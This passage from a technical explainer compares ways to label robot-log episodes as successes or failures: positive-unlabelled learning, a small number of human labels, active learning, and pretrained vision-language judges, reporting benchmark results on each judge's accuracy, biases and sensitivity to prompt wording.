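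For a robot log, using the share of successes among the unlabelled episodes avoids the mismatch without moving any data. The error would have been small in the 2020 study by Żołna and colleagues, because only one success in 16 became a demonstration.

No algorithm performed best in every test, and some early ones did well. When settings were chosen using the accuracy proxy, CVIR, which discards likely successes before each training pass, came within two percentage points of the best accuracy on both CIFAR-10 tasks and on one task with larger photographs. All these tests used random labelling, so we can't tell from them which algorithm best handles a demonstrator's quirks.

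### What a few human labels add

Someone who watched 100 random unlabelled episodes from the invented log would find about 25 successes and 75 failures. These episodes give an estimate of α and can also be used to test directly whether the classifier recognises successes by the policies, which demonstrations can't test. A classifier that requires both a stack and the lamp would accept every demonstration but reject 22 or 23 of these 25 successes.

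The labelled failures can also go into the loss. The PU loss estimates the loss on failures as R⁻(U) − ηR⁻(P), while labelled failures measure the same quantity directly as (1 − η)R⁻(N), where R⁻(N) is their average loss. A combined loss takes a weighted average of the two:

ηR⁺(P) + λ(1 − η)R⁻(N) + (1 − λ)[R⁻(U) − ηR⁻(P)]

Setting λ to 0 gives the PU loss, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training on labelled successes and failures. The bracketed term can still fall below zero, so it needs the non-negative correction.

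If the loss counts mistakes, a fixed classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a true failure term of 0.0375. The 75 labelled failures estimate this term with a standard error of 0.019, as do the 40 demonstrations and the remaining 860 unlabelled episodes together. Averaging the two estimates lowers the standard error to 0.013. Half an hour of watching thus provides as much information about failures as the rest of the log, and the estimate from the labelled failures doesn't depend on the demonstrations being typical. Wang and colleagues, citing 2017 work by Sakai and colleagues, point out that some labelled negatives can greatly improve a classifier.

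Labelling episodes that the classifier accepts can be more useful for training than labelling random ones. The classifier with a precision of 0.59 wrongly accepts 156 failures, which make up about one in six of the unlabelled episodes but about two in five of the accepted ones. Labelling accepted episodes also measures precision directly, without α.

Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, provide the first theory of how many such requests a learner needs. In their setting, a request brings an answer only if the example is positive, and then only with probability ω. Otherwise the learner finds out nothing. When α is known, the method works as follows:

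1. Keep every available classifier that accepts no more than about a share α of the unlabelled examples.
2. Request a label only for an example on which the remaining classifiers disagree.
3. If the answer is "positive", discard every classifier that rejected the example.
4. Stop when the remaining classifiers disagree on very few examples.

The learner never sees a labelled negative, so it relies on the limit in step 1 to rule out classifiers that accept too much. The number of requests grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed. Halving ε therefore adds a roughly constant number of requests, whereas learning from random examples would take about twice as many examples. The number of requests also grows in proportion to 1/ω and to the square of a measure of how widely nearly correct classifiers can disagree. When α is unknown, a version of the method narrows it down by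 repeated halving.

The result requires that one of the available classifiers makes no mistakes, which is doubtful for camera images. It also assumes that the labeller cannot identify failures, but a person watching a failed attempt in a robotics laboratory can usually say that it failed. This assumption fits better when the camera may miss a success, because a viewer can then confirm only the successes it recorded.

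Episodes chosen because classifiers disagree on them are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate α or the overall error rate. A laboratory that picks episodes this way should keep a separate random set for testing.

### Pretrained models as judges

A vision-language model can classify whether the robot succeeded from a video of the episode and the instruction. It needs no demonstrations of the task, and because it isn't trained on the log, it can't learn which person or lamp appears in the demonstrations.

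TOPReward, the method of Chen and colleagues that reads a progress score from the probability of the word "True", also has a version for detecting success:

1. Show the model successively longer beginnings of the video. For each, subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".
2. Average this margin over the last three beginnings and subtract the average over the first three.
3. Show the whole video, ask whether the robot completed the task, and subtract the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes".
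4. Rescale the results of steps 2 and 3 to have the same mean and spread over all test episodes, then add them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 279 real episodes from low-cost robot arms, of which 150 succeeded. The AUC was 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, and 0.939 with its 8-billion-parameter version. Robometer, which was trained on robot data with known outcomes, reached 0.930. An earlier method that prompts a model for numerical progress scores reached 0.728. With only 279 episodes, the smaller Qwen model's lead over Robometer could easily be due to chance.

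The two collections share only six tasks, and the benchmark's task counts suggest that most of the successes and failures came from different tasks, so some of the separation could reflect differences between the tasks. An AUC also measures only the ranking. Deciding how many of the 960 unlabelled episodes to accept would still require labelled examples or an estimate of α, so the judge does not entirely remove the need for a prior.

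The same study weighted actions in 50 demonstrations per task by how much they raised the progress score. On six real tasks, with ten attempts each and partial credit allowed, policies trained this way scored 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary behaviour cloning. This is evidence that the progress scores can pick out better actions within demonstrations. Because all the recordings were demonstrations, the result doesn't show whether the scores would work on a log full of failures.

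Chen's RoboJev, from October 2026, gives a more recent comparison. It adapts a 27-billion-parameter model, using 52,598 robot episodes, to output a probability of success. The table shows AUC and balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. The familiar robot is a type of arm that appeared in RoboJev's training data. The other episodes come from laboratories and set-ups that did not.

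| Judge | Familiar robot: AUC | Familiar robot: balanced accuracy | New laboratories: AUC | New laboratories: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.993 | 95.2% | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| Same model before adaptation | 0.979 | 88.1% | 0.900 | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.862 | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 92.8% | 0.865 | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 91.9% | 0.861 | 73.9% |
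| Robometer | 0.777 | 67.7% | 0.818 | 59.8% |

Training on robot episodes helped with the familiar robot but not with new laboratories. The comparison with the GPT and Claude models is uneven because those models received four images per episode, while RoboJev received ten, plus final views from any other cameras. The GPT models had also labelled some of RoboJev's training data, and Chen looked at the test sets during development. Robometer scored 0.777 here but 0.930 in the TOPReward test, which shows how much a judge's score depends on the episodes used.

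RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one data-centre GPU, so it could evaluate the 960 unlabelled episodes in around four minutes for less than 20 cents, excluding video processing. Chen has not measured how its outputs affect a policy.

### Errors that judges make

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where small parts have to make contact. Judging whether a peg is fully in its hole may depend on a few dozen pixels. Gemini's average rose by 2.3 points when it first chose the relevant part of the image and then judged a cropped video. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

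Newer models may already do much better. FailBench and the tests of RoboJev both use episodes from ArmnetBench, a collection by Selvaraj and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on the ArmnetBench episodes in FailBench, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.93 on those used to test RoboJev. The two sets of episodes are different, so the difference in scores may not be entirely due to the models.

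All five judges trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they came from, though two were only slightly worse. One of the five, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of its original test episodes were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On FailBench's balanced set, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

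Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it often included a doubt before the model answered "success" anyway. In one case, the reasoning described an apple in an empty bowl. The researchers had no fixed procedure for this reading, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is. If judges do lean towards "success", a log with many failures would get the most wrong labels, because each failure is another chance for a false positive.

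Rewording the instruction can also change the score a model gives. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 2,390 real episodes from 1 to 5 under several instructions with the same meaning. When the rewording turned an action into a goal or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of episodes a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The rate was 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

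Two specialised RoboReward models gave contradictory verdicts on only 9% and 11% of episodes. Jeung and colleagues credit training on robot episodes with known rewards, but their test uses episodes from the RoboReward team's own benchmark, which may favour these models. In FailBench, the larger RoboReward model was less accurate than the general model it came from. A PU classifier receives no instruction, so its verdicts can't change with the wording. Someone using a judge could try several wordings of the instruction and have a person watch the episodes where the verdicts differ.

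Prompt format also affects the progress scores. When Chen and colleagues put their prompt in the standard chat format, the average correlation between the 8-billion-parameter model's scores and frame order fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

The person who labelled 200 videos from public collections for Chen's tests could not clearly judge 65 of them. RoboJev was 93.3% accurate on the other 135, but that figure doesn't apply to a whole log, which may include unclear episodes too. Its probabilities were also less reliable in new laboratories, where they were often too low, so a cut-off that works in one laboratory may reject too many successes in another. If the scores are used as rewards, a policy can exploit their errors as it would a classifier's.

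### Comparing a judge with a PU classifier

None of these studies tests a judge and a PU classifier on the same episodes, so we have no direct evidence of which gives better rewards. Their published figures are hard to compare because precision depends on the share of episodes that succeeded. Suppose a judge correctly labels 78% of successes and 78% of failures, roughly the level of the better judges in new laboratories. On the invented log, it would accept about 187 successes and 158 failures, for a precision of 0.54. If it labelled 95% of each correctly, roughly RoboJev's level on the familiar robot, its precision would be 0.86. The example PU classifier's precision of 0.59 is between these two values, but its numbers are invented.

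A laboratory could make the comparison on its own log. The precision formula also applies to judges, and all 40 demonstrations can test a judge's recall because it trained on none of them. The same 100 human-labelled episodes can test both methods, provided that the PU classifier did not train on them. This test should reveal only a large difference. If the two methods disagree on 20 of the 100 episodes, the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance only if one method is right on at least 15 of those 20.

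The choice between a PU-trained classifier and a pretrained video model may also become less clear-cut, because pretraining can replace the training step in PU learning too. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretrained model that takes the labelled positives and the unlabelled examples together as input and classifies the unlabelled ones without further training. So far, it works only on tables of numbers.
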